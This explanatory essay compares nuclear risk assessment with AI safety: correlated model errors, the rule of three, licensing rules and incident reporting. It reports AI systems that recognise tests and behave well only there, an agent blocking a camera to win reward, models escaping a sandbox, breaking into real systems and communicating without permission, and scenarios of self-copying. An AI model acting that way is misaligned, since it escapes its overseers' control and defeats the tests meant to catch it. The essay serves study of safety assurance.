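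Voting among models has the same problem. In a test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models, and all of them were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 62. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors were unrelated, all 15 would have been wrong on about one question in 33,000. Errors in the answer key might account for some of the difference.

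### Many copies of one model

A company may also run thousands of copies of one model. In the NRC's terms, the copies share a manufacturer and maintenance, and a bad update can affect them all at once. Nuclear engineers have the same worry about ordinary software. Ma and colleagues cite redundant programs that perform the same function as an example of parts that could fail together.

Copies don't always give the same answer, because language models choose their words partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to separate two kinds of error:

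error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, but the bias stayed the same.

Suppose a model's squared bias is 4 and its variance is 12, so its total error is 16. Averaging four attempts reduces the error to 4 + 12/4 = 7, and averaging 32 reduces it to about 4.4, but no number of attempts can reduce it below the squared bias of 4. A company that uses copies of a model to check one another can therefore catch mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but not mistakes that the copies consistently share.

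### When somebody looks for the weak point

A measured failure rate depends on which situations the testers include and how often. It can be written as

failure rate = sum of (how common each situation is × the chance of failure in it)

An attacker changes how often each situation occurs. If a filter fails in only one situation, and ordinary users meet that situation once in a million times, its measured failure rate will be one in a million. But someone who knows about the situation can return to it every time. The failure rate measured in ordinary use doesn't indicate how hard that situation is to find.

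A random setting has a one-in-a-million chance of opening a briefcase lock with three dials of 100 positions each. If each dial clicks at its correct position, that chance stays the same, but a thief who searches one dial at a time needs at most 300 tries. People who design several safeguards for an AI system therefore have reason to limit the number of attempts to get past them and to avoid revealing which safeguard stopped an attempt.

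Training can find a failure even if no person is looking for one or intends any harm. In *MONA*, for example, ordinary training led an agent to block a camera. Counting how often an agent blocks the camera while moving at random would not have predicted this, because training searched for whatever earned the most reward.

Jackson and colleagues find that most models of AI risk don't handle these problems well. The models usually describe one typical attack on fixed defenses, although attackers and defenders adapt to each other, sometimes within hours. Most also treat the steps of an attack as independent, which is the mistake Touzet and colleagues warn about. But an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Without that assumption of independence, analysts would have to consider 10 possible pairwise connections among five factors and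 45 among ten.

Nuclear regulators treat attackers differently from faulty pumps. In the United States, the NRC specifies a "design basis threat", an attack that every nuclear power plant must be able to withstand. It includes armed assault, vehicle bombs, help from an insider and computer attacks. The NRC keeps the details secret and tests plants' defenses with mock attacks.

This requirement doesn't rest on an estimate of how often attacks occur, which would be unreliable because attackers choose their targets partly by how well defended they are. But someone still has to decide how strong the specified attack should be, and a plant that can withstand it may not withstand a stronger one. The fixed list of accidents has the same weakness.

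An AI regulator could copy this approach by specifying the attackers' skills, time, tools and number of attempts, and then hiring people to attempt such attacks. If the attacker is the AI system itself, the regulator would have to specify how capable that system is, which is harder if the system is smarter than the people testing it.

### Evident and hidden failures

Some failures go unnoticed until the failed part is needed. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), Rogero, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, illustrates this with car tires. A flat tire is an evident failure because the driver soon notices it. A flat spare is a hidden failure because the driver may not notice it until another tire goes flat. Similarly, nobody may notice that a rarely used valve in a refinery is stuck open until a furnace malfunctions and someone has to cut off its fuel.

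Engineers look for hidden failures by testing equipment before they need it. Suppose a valve sticks about once in ten years, and staff repair it as soon as a test reveals the problem. If they test it once a year, each failure goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the valve is stuck about 5% of the time. With monthly tests, that falls to about 0.4%.

This works because a valve behaves the same way during a test as it does in use. Bengio and colleagues noted that some AI models behave differently when they are being tested, and participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised the same concern.

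Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. A thousand tests would then reveal about one case of misbehavior instead of ten. A hundred thousand tests would give a much more precise estimate, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate. Test recognition can also undermine several safeguards at once if developers chose and adjusted all of them using the same tests.

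Rogero mainly fears that training turns evident failures into hidden ones. Developers can learn something important by putting a model in a simulated situation that tempts it to deceive them. But if they then train the model to pass such tests, it may pass without becoming more honest. Training a model against a detector creates the same problem.

### Strategies that need no probabilities

In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against adversaries who adapt. Engineers, doctors, soldiers and investors often face risks they can't quantify, and use rules of thumb that work without probabilities.

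Gutfraind and Bier recommend a catalog of more than 100 such strategies, in five overlapping groups:

- Structural strategies make a system more robust in advance. Examples include safety margins, gaps that stop damage from spreading and several different filters on a model's inputs and outputs.
- Reactive strategies detect trouble early and contain it.
- Formal strategies are step-by-step methods for finding dangers, such as drawing a fault tree without putting numbers on it.
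- Strategies against adversaries include secrecy, decoys and unpredictable defenses.
- Long-term strategies spread decisions over time. A company might build and release a system in stages, so that it can learn from each one.

An unpredictable defense can work without an estimate of the threat. Suppose a guard can watch only one of four doors. If the guard follows a fixed schedule, a burglar who learns it will always choose an unwatched door. If the guard picks a door at random each time, a burglar has a 25% chance of meeting the guard, no matter which door the burglar chooses or how often burglars come.

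There is little evidence for the catalog as a whole. In an earlier project, engineers reviewed it for ways to stop a language model from making things up. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and had already considered or used another 31%. This suggests the catalog can give engineers ideas, but doesn't show that the ideas reduced the number of failures. The project also didn't consider attackers.

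Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safeguards can create new ways to fail, as at Three Mile Island, and that using probabilities may lead to cheaper solutions once there is enough data. These strategies also give a regulator no way to judge when a system is safe enough, however many of them a company adopts.

Bye discusses a design strategy that avoids part of this problem. A nuclear plant might use AI for ordinary control but confine it to a narrow set of inputs and outputs, and rely on a traditional safety system to shut down the reactor if the AI fails. The case for safety would then rest on equipment that engineers already know how to test. This is harder to arrange for a general-purpose AI agent, which is useful largely because it isn't confined to a narrow task.

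### Whether AI failures will mostly be accidents

Much of the worry about AI that seeks out weak points assumes that it will pursue its goals consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, questioned this assumption because people, who are probably the smartest animals on Earth, often undermine their own plans and change their minds. AI might also be a "hot mess." In a small survey among animals, humans, organizations and AI systems, people judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent.

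In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea by measuring what share of AI models' error came from variance. A share of 0 means a model makes the same mistakes every time, and a share of 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually collecting at least 30 attempts at each.

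The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about equally accurate but less consistent in their errors.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as consistent or slightly less so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward a mathematical goal. The larger of these models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

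Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still worry about AI that consistently pursues a bad goal because its developers rewarded the wrong thing.

If they are right, redundancy should work better on AI than the studies of shared errors suggest, because combining several attempts can cancel out inconsistent mistakes. But this helps only if someone can compare the attempts before acting on them. For example, once an AI agent has deleted a database, comparing that attempt with 31 others won't restore it.

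Inconsistent failures can also happen together. Suppose each copy of a model fails 1% of the time on nine of every ten tasks, but 50% of the time on the tenth, which is long and difficult. Each copy then fails 5.9% of the time overall. Three copies would all fail on about one task in 80, because they struggle with the same tasks, even if each makes a different mistake. If their failures were unrelated to the task, all three would fail on only about one in 4,900.

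In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM argued that the study's definition of incoherence is misleading. Under that definition, a superintelligence that almost never made mistakes would count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were inconsistent. A broken model would count as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same answer. RobertM also argued that most of the results on model size contradicted the study's claim, and that small experiments couldn't support conclusions about superintelligence.

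In replies to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that their blog post had overstated some implications. They revised the post but maintained that the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors is extremely robust, and that trends in small models often predict how larger ones behave.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* accepts this link but explains it differently. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one. If so, longer attempts would produce more varied errors because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

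*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also accepts the finding but argues that the paper treats three different problems as one. A model may lose track of an instruction it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have bad values. The post predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency in long tasks, and proposes testing this by repeating the instruction just before the model acts to see whether the error disappears. If the prediction is correct, better engineering could prevent many of these accidents, and bad values would then cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

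The disagreement matters most for an AI that deliberately hides its goals. The researchers argue that its failures would count as bias because it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. That is true if the experiment can observe the outcome, but they could measure bias only on tasks with a known right answer, which they acknowledge limits what they can learn about hidden objectives. A model that recognized the tests and answered them correctly would show no error of either kind.

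## What years of operation can prove about reactors and about AI models

Ruling out a rare failure takes far more experience than ruling out a common one, and experience with one machine is weaker evidence about a different one. A reactor that has run for forty years without an accident has therefore proved less than it appears to, and so has a chatbot after a billion harmless conversations. These limits apply even though ordinary use might seem a better guide to AI models than tests, since the models may behave differently when people test them.

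### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3%, the machine gets through 100 trials only about 5% of the time. Someone who sees 100 trials without a failure can therefore be fairly confident that p is no higher than 3%. In general, after n trials without a failure,

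95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true rate may be far below the limit, but a clean record alone can't show that.

It takes about 30,000 reactor-years without a core damage accident to support the NRC's benchmark of one per 10,000 reactor-years. The world's roughly 440 power reactors would take 68 years to accumulate that many. Supporting a rate of one in 100 million, Russell's limit for extinction, would take 300 million reactor-years, or about 680,000 years with the same number of reactors.

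Safe reactors could also fail this test through bad luck. If their true rate were one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, ten times better than the benchmark, they would still have a 26% chance of at least one accident in 30,000 reactor-years. After one accident, supporting the claim that they meet the benchmark would take about 47,000 reactor-years instead of 30,000.

### Counting the world's accidents

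The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* puts the world's experience with commercial reactors at more than 20,000 reactor-years. That experience includes several accidents, so analysts can estimate the accident rate by dividing accidents by reactor-years, though they disagree about both numbers.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts only commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted. By the end of 2012 there had been eight in 15,247 reactor-years of operation. Three were at Fukushima, two were at Saint-Laurent in France, and the others were at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. One of the Saint-Laurent accidents melted just 50 kilograms of fuel.

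Other counts differ widely. The World Nuclear Association lists only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers, writing before Fukushima, counted Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British reactor that made plutonium for weapons. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts every event that damaged a core. Siu and colleagues list an estimate by the analyst Cochran, who included experimental reactors that had supplied the grid at some point.

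| Source | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 2 | over 20,000 | over 10,000 reactor-years |
| Institution of Mechanical Engineers | 3 | 14,000 | 4,600 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | over 19,000 | 1,900 |
| Cochran | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |

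Cochran also calculated that boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's or a related type had three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years, or one in about 630. Lelieveld, of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany, cites about 20 core melts since the early 1950s, including those in military reactors.

Raju found that the IAEA keeps no comprehensive record of core damage accidents. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reconstructed one from published literature and showed that the probability of an accident depends heavily on how "accident" is defined. In five randomly chosen years, the chance of an accident at level 7, the top of the international scale, was 14%, compared with 67% for one at level 4 or above.

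Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors also contribute to the total reactor-years. That is correct for calculating an average rate. But one tsunami caused all three accidents, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated accidents would, and the uncertainty around the average should be wider.

### Comparing the record with the calculations

Manufacturers calculate accident frequencies far lower than any of these rates. Raju cites about one core damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for the EPR, a French design, and one in 2 million for the American AP1000. If every reactor in the world had matched the AP1000 figure, the chance of even one such accident by 2012 would have been below 1%.

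Raju concludes that the manufacturers' method is seriously flawed. He also tried a model in which the accident rate fell steadily as the industry gained experience. Even counting Fukushima as one accident, he put the chance that the EPR's figure is right at about one in 100 billion. He adds that the industry doesn't rely on such figures when it negotiates who will pay for an accident.

The argument is weaker for new designs than that tiny number suggests. Raju's model assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the early days. The manufacturers' figures imply designs roughly 700 to 1,000 times safer than the historical average, so his assumption almost rules those figures out from the start. Also, none of the accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000. But experience can't confirm the manufacturers' figures. The AP1000s in operation have together run for fewer than 50 reactor-years,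 and even 50 reactor-years without an accident would only support an upper limit of one accident per 17 reactor-years.

Siu and colleagues object to pooling the world's reactors because plants differ in design, location and regulation, and owners have modified many of them after accidents. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats reactors as interchangeable and unchanging. Still, the researchers think a large gap between the accident record and the calculations should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

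A comparison within the United States is fairer, though still rough. Siu and colleagues collected recent calculated frequencies of core damage accidents for 61 American reactors. The average is about one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. The American record is one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the calculated rate, the chance of at least one accident in that time is about one in six, so the record is consistent with the calculations but doesn't confirm them. From the record alone, Siu and colleagues estimate a rate between one accident in 100,000 reactor-years and one in about 1,250.

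The calculated average implies a 0.5% chance each year of a core damage accident somewhere in the United States, or about one accident in 200 years. Checking that average against experience would take centuries, and the reactors would change many times during that period.

Smaller failures provide evidence sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on Wellock's history of nuclear risk, reports that the rate of these failures fell more than fourfold after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The drop is good evidence of better maintenance and operation, but weaker evidence about accidents like Fukushima, which began with a tsunami rather than a series of small faults. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) found that accidents were becoming rarer but more severe.

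### One design or many

Pooling makes more sense when reactors are alike. The French utility EDF runs 57 power reactors, and all but one belong to three standard series: 32 reactors of about 900 megawatts, 20 of about 1,300 and four of about 1,450. When engineers solve a problem at one reactor, they can often use the same solution throughout its series. IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* reports the industry's view that repeating a design also helps builders keep their expertise from one project to the next.

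The 900-megawatt reactors still operating have together run for roughly 1,400 reactor-years without core damage. By the rule of three, that record supports an upper limit of about one in 470 per reactor-year on the rate of core damage. Although this is one of the world's largest groups of similar reactors, its record is still far too short to support a limit of one in 10,000.

Similar reactors can also share defects. In late 2021, EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at the Civaux 1 reactor. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension slowly cracks in contact with a corrosive fluid, in this case hot water. EDF shut down all four reactors in the 1,450-megawatt series and later found similar cracks in some of the 1,300-megawatt ones. The pipe layout in these newer series put extra stress on the metal, and the older 900-megawatt reactors were much less affected.

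EDF's nuclear output in France fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, its lowest in more than thirty years. The cracks contributed to the drop, as did delayed maintenance and hot weather. The cracks did not cause an accident, and EDF could make the same repair at one reactor after another.

American utilities bought reactors from four main manufacturers and often had each plant designed separately. The calculated core damage frequencies that Siu and colleagues collected range from about one in 250,000 to one in 10,000 per year. Because the plants differ, a design defect is less likely to affect all the country's reactors at once, but a good record at one plant is also weaker evidence about the others.

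### What testing can prove about software

Computer scientists faced the same arithmetic when airlines and nuclear plants began to rely on software. Aviation rules called for critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this demand isn't absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years of flying.

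It is difficult to show that a system meets the requirement. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of more than a million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure isn't enough for a reliable estimate.

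They found an exception for systems that make few decisions and can be tested much faster than they work. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure depends on how many decisions the system makes in those ten hours of use:

| Decisions in real use | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.1 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
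| 1 per month | 16 days |

Aircraft controls make at least ten decisions a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them. Redundant programs don't remove the problem either, because engineers would need about as much testing to show that the programs rarely fail together.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the question by asking what someone with no other information should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance of another t hours without one is

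t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion reached 50%.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

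Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held, but faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible. The main doubt could then be whether the simulation was right. Suppose a nuclear shutdown system passes three billion simulated tests, enough to support a failure rate of one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator misses a fault that causes a failure once in 100,000 real demands, that possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.00001, or one in 10 million, to the estimated failure rate. This is 100 times the rate the tests seemed to support, and running more of the same tests wouldn't reduce it.

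They also denied having set a universal numerical limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

### How quickly AI models change

A reactor can run for forty years on the same basic design, but a leading AI model may stay current for only a few months. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A model that is current from June to September has a large operating record, but that record doesn't cover a tax season.

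AI models can change a lot between versions. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its coding agents became about twice as likely to finish a two-to-four-hour task. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles in about the time between the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor.

Evidence about one model is still some evidence about the next. The two may share training data, methods and developers, so faults and strengths may carry over. But nobody knows how much to discount the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software. They asked, for example, whether building a system that lands an aircraft is similar to building one that controls it throughout a flight.

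They also calculated what a run of successful products can show about the next one. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer started with no information about it, the expected chance of another success is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten safe models in a row, the formula gives 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the eleventh will be unsafe. Even after 100, the chance is about 1%. Stronger confidence has to come from some other reason to trust the method, such as understanding why it works. The formula also assumes that each new model is as easy to make safe as the last, which is optimistic if each one is more capable.

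A more capable model may also face situations that its predecessor never did. No company would let a model run its payroll for a month if the model could barely write a spreadsheet formula. A model that can't find security flaws can't exploit them, so its clean record doesn't show whether it would if it could. Similarly, the Chicago pile ran at too low a power to show how xenon would affect later reactors.

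The same model may behave differently in a new setting. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of an operating system varies greatly from one site to another. Touzet and colleagues warn that observing a model in the laboratory gives little certainty about how it will behave elsewhere or interact with users and other AI systems.

### Evidence that nuclear engineers can't collect

AI developers have some large advantages over reactor operators. Copies of a model are identical, whereas even two French reactors of the same series have different welds, rivers and staff. The most popular chatbots can reach a billion conversations within weeks. Developers can therefore quickly measure very low rates of a failure that could happen in any conversation, such as a rude reply.

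Developers can also rerun a model in exactly the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. Nobody can rerun the night of the Chernobyl accident with two more control rods inserted, except in a simulation. Butler and Finelli's exception may apply to testing an AI system that will make only one important decision a month. Developers would need realistic test cases and a reliable way to judge the answers, and both are much harder to get for a month of office work than for a yes-or-no decision.

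Developers can test a new version of a model on old conversations. This catches many faults that an update introduced, but the test soon becomes unrealistic. If the new model gives a different first answer, the user's recorded second message is a reply to something the new model never wrote.

Finally, developers can repair every copy of a model almost at once, whereas EDF had to cut out and replace pipes. But a repair can introduce a new fault everywhere just as quickly. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on January 15, 1990. AT&T had recently installed a defective software update in its long-distance switches, which repeatedly knocked one another out of service for about nine hours. Much of the switches' earlier record came from running the previous version of the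 software.

### A billion harmless conversations

Suppose a model has held a billion conversations with no known serious harm. By the rule of three, the rate of serious harm is at most about three per billion conversations, as long as future conversations resemble past ones and people would have noticed any serious harm. If people notice only one serious harm in ten, the limit rises to about 30 per billion.

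Now suppose the main worry is how an AI agent behaves when it discovers that it could copy itself to an outside computer without anyone noticing. The table shows what the same billion conversations can establish about this behavior, depending on how often the situation arises. The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with no observed failures, at the same 95% level.

| The situation arises once in | Expected cases in the record | Upper limit on failures when it arises |
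|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 million | 10 | 26% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 95% |
| 10 billion | probably none | no useful limit |

(The rule of three is slightly too high for very small numbers of trials, so the 26% and 95% come from the exact formula, assuming exactly ten cases and one case.)

If the situation arises once in 100 million conversations, the billion conversations are compatible with a model that copies itself in a quarter of the cases where it can, or about once in 400 million conversations. The overall limit of three per billion still holds, but only while such opportunities remain rare.

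Suppose the company then lets the model work as an agent on thousands of computers, where it gets an opportunity to copy itself once in 10,000 tasks. A billion tasks would contain 100,000 opportunities, and a model that failed in a quarter of them would copy itself 25,000 times. Someone who applied the old limit to the new work would have expected at most three cases, and would have been wrong even if the model had not changed.

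A billion conversations may also be less varied than one would expect. Suppose every copy of a model behaves well until some event that hasn't happened yet, such as a change in the company's leadership. The conversations all come from before the event, so another billion from the same month would add no evidence about what the copies do after it. Fukushima's reactors had likewise run for many years without being hit by a tsunami as large as the one in 2011.

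Developers who suspect a particular danger can test for it instead of waiting for it to arise. If they staged the self-copying opportunity 3,000 times and the model never took it, they could conclude that the failure rate in those tests was below about one in 1,000. They would learn far more from this than from ten cases scattered through a billion conversations, provided that the model can't tell the staged opportunity from a real one and the developers have thought of the right situation to stage.

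## Operating rules, licensing and learning from accidents

A staged test protects people only if someone has to act on a bad result. At a nuclear plant, written operating limits specify when staff must stop, and a regulator can suspend the plant's license if they don't. In January 2025 Yudkowsky argued in a social media thread that AI companies fell short even of Chernobyl's standard because they had no comparable rulebook. Chernobyl's rulebook set a minimum number of control rods for the core, and the operators broke that rule.

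Yudkowsky's complaint may seem odd, since he considers procedures close to worthless without a theory behind them. He cited Chernobyl because even its designers had identified a quantity that mattered and written down a limit for it, not because he considered the plant a model.

### Whether AI companies have a book

By January 2025, several AI companies had something like a book of operating rules. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Anthropic's policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

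The limits in these documents need a safety margin. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that no small team of testers can discover everything a model can do before the whole internet starts using it.

In the United States, a nuclear plant's operating limits are part of its license, so the owner can't relax them without the NRC's approval. Each limit comes with a required response if the plant doesn't meet it. For example, if one of two diesel generators breaks down, the staff typically have 72 hours to repair it before they must start shutting the reactor down. The table compares such rules with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, and with the old version of that policy.

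| Rule | Limit | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fewer than the equivalent of 15 rods in the core | Shut down |
| Typical American plant | One of two diesel generators out for 72 hours | Shut down |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A model reaches the next capability level without the required protections | Pause development and deployment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all the company's researchers, or has made AI progress twice as fast | Publish a risk report with outside review, and work on security and monitoring projects |

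Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. It still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. The company also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments."

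The new limit on AI research is harder to check than a count of control rods. Suppose computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two years' gains into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic would have to notice such a change, compare it with the fastest progress over at least three earlier generations of models, and decide whether AI had plausibly caused much of it.

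Anthropic dropped the pause commitment mainly because of competition. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund mention a second reason, that a company facing an expensive pause has an incentive not to admit that its model has reached the point that requires one. They were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept.

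Critics disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. The first policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," and the second extended this exception to cases where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

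Anthropic can also revise its policy whenever it likes. It has published nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. An outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but the February version required outside review of a risk report only if the model was extremely capable and the report was heavily redacted. Otherwise Anthropic could review its own risk reports, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework.

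California's SB 53 gives such documents some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But each company writes its own framework and can change it if it explains why. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary but "morally binding" safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves."

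Yudkowsky was wrong that AI companies had no rulebook, but Anthropic's no longer contains its clearest equivalent of the rod rule. The rod rule was a poor standard. The operators didn't know its main purpose, and even a core with 15 rods would have shut down dangerously slowly. Writing a binding limit is easy, but choosing the right number takes the kind of understanding that Yudkowsky says is missing.

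### How nuclear operators learn from one another

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power, and someone noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

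In December 1979, nine months after the accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to close this gap. Plants send it reports of equipment failures and mistakes. INPO looks for events that could happen elsewhere and tells the other plants what to change. Its inspection teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work and check whether the plant has acted on earlier warnings. INPO then grades the plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but the heads of the other utilities learn them, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

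Utilities accept this partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Most also sell electricity in different regions, so a utility that reports frankly doesn't lose customers to a rival.

Chernobyl's operators hadn't received an adequate warning either, although engineers had found the flaw in the control rods three years earlier. In 1989, nuclear operators from around the world met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which shares reports and organizes inspections across borders but can't order a plant to close.

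Besides these private arrangements, American plants must report emergencies to the NRC within an hour and many lesser events within four to eight hours. A written account usually follows within 60 days, and the NRC publishes it.

The rate of smaller failures fell more than fourfold after the two accidents, but it is hard to separate the effect of INPO and WANO from that of stricter regulation. Old problems also recurred. Astral Codex Ten describes a night in June 1985 when a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open again, amid twelve equipment failures in about twenty minutes. Two operators ran to locked basement rooms to restart the cooling pumps by hand.

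A warning also doesn't help if its recipient prefers not to act. In December 1999, a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. The Japanese utility TEPCO, a member of WANO, considered higher sea walls for Fukushima but rejected them. According to Astral Codex Ten, its managers feared that visible improvements would suggest that nuclear power was unsafe.

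### What AI companies report

In July 2026, AI companies began to learn from one another's accidents in a similar but less organized way. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed testing environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. On July 30, it reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

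While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

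All four cases had the same cause. A configuration error had left the tests, all built by one outside company, connected to the internet, even though Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) admits that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defense. Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the isolation before each test, state what the model may and may not do, and monitor it continuously. INPO's recommendations work similarly, but its inspectors return to check whether plants have followed them.

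Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company would have caught these incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. He noted that a team at OpenAI had seen its models communicating without permission in late May, but nobody had escalated the matter. The manufacturer of the Davis-Besse reactor had failed in a similar way. Casar asked for Anthropic's rules on when staff must report an incident to their leaders, the people affected and the government, but he didn't get a full answer.

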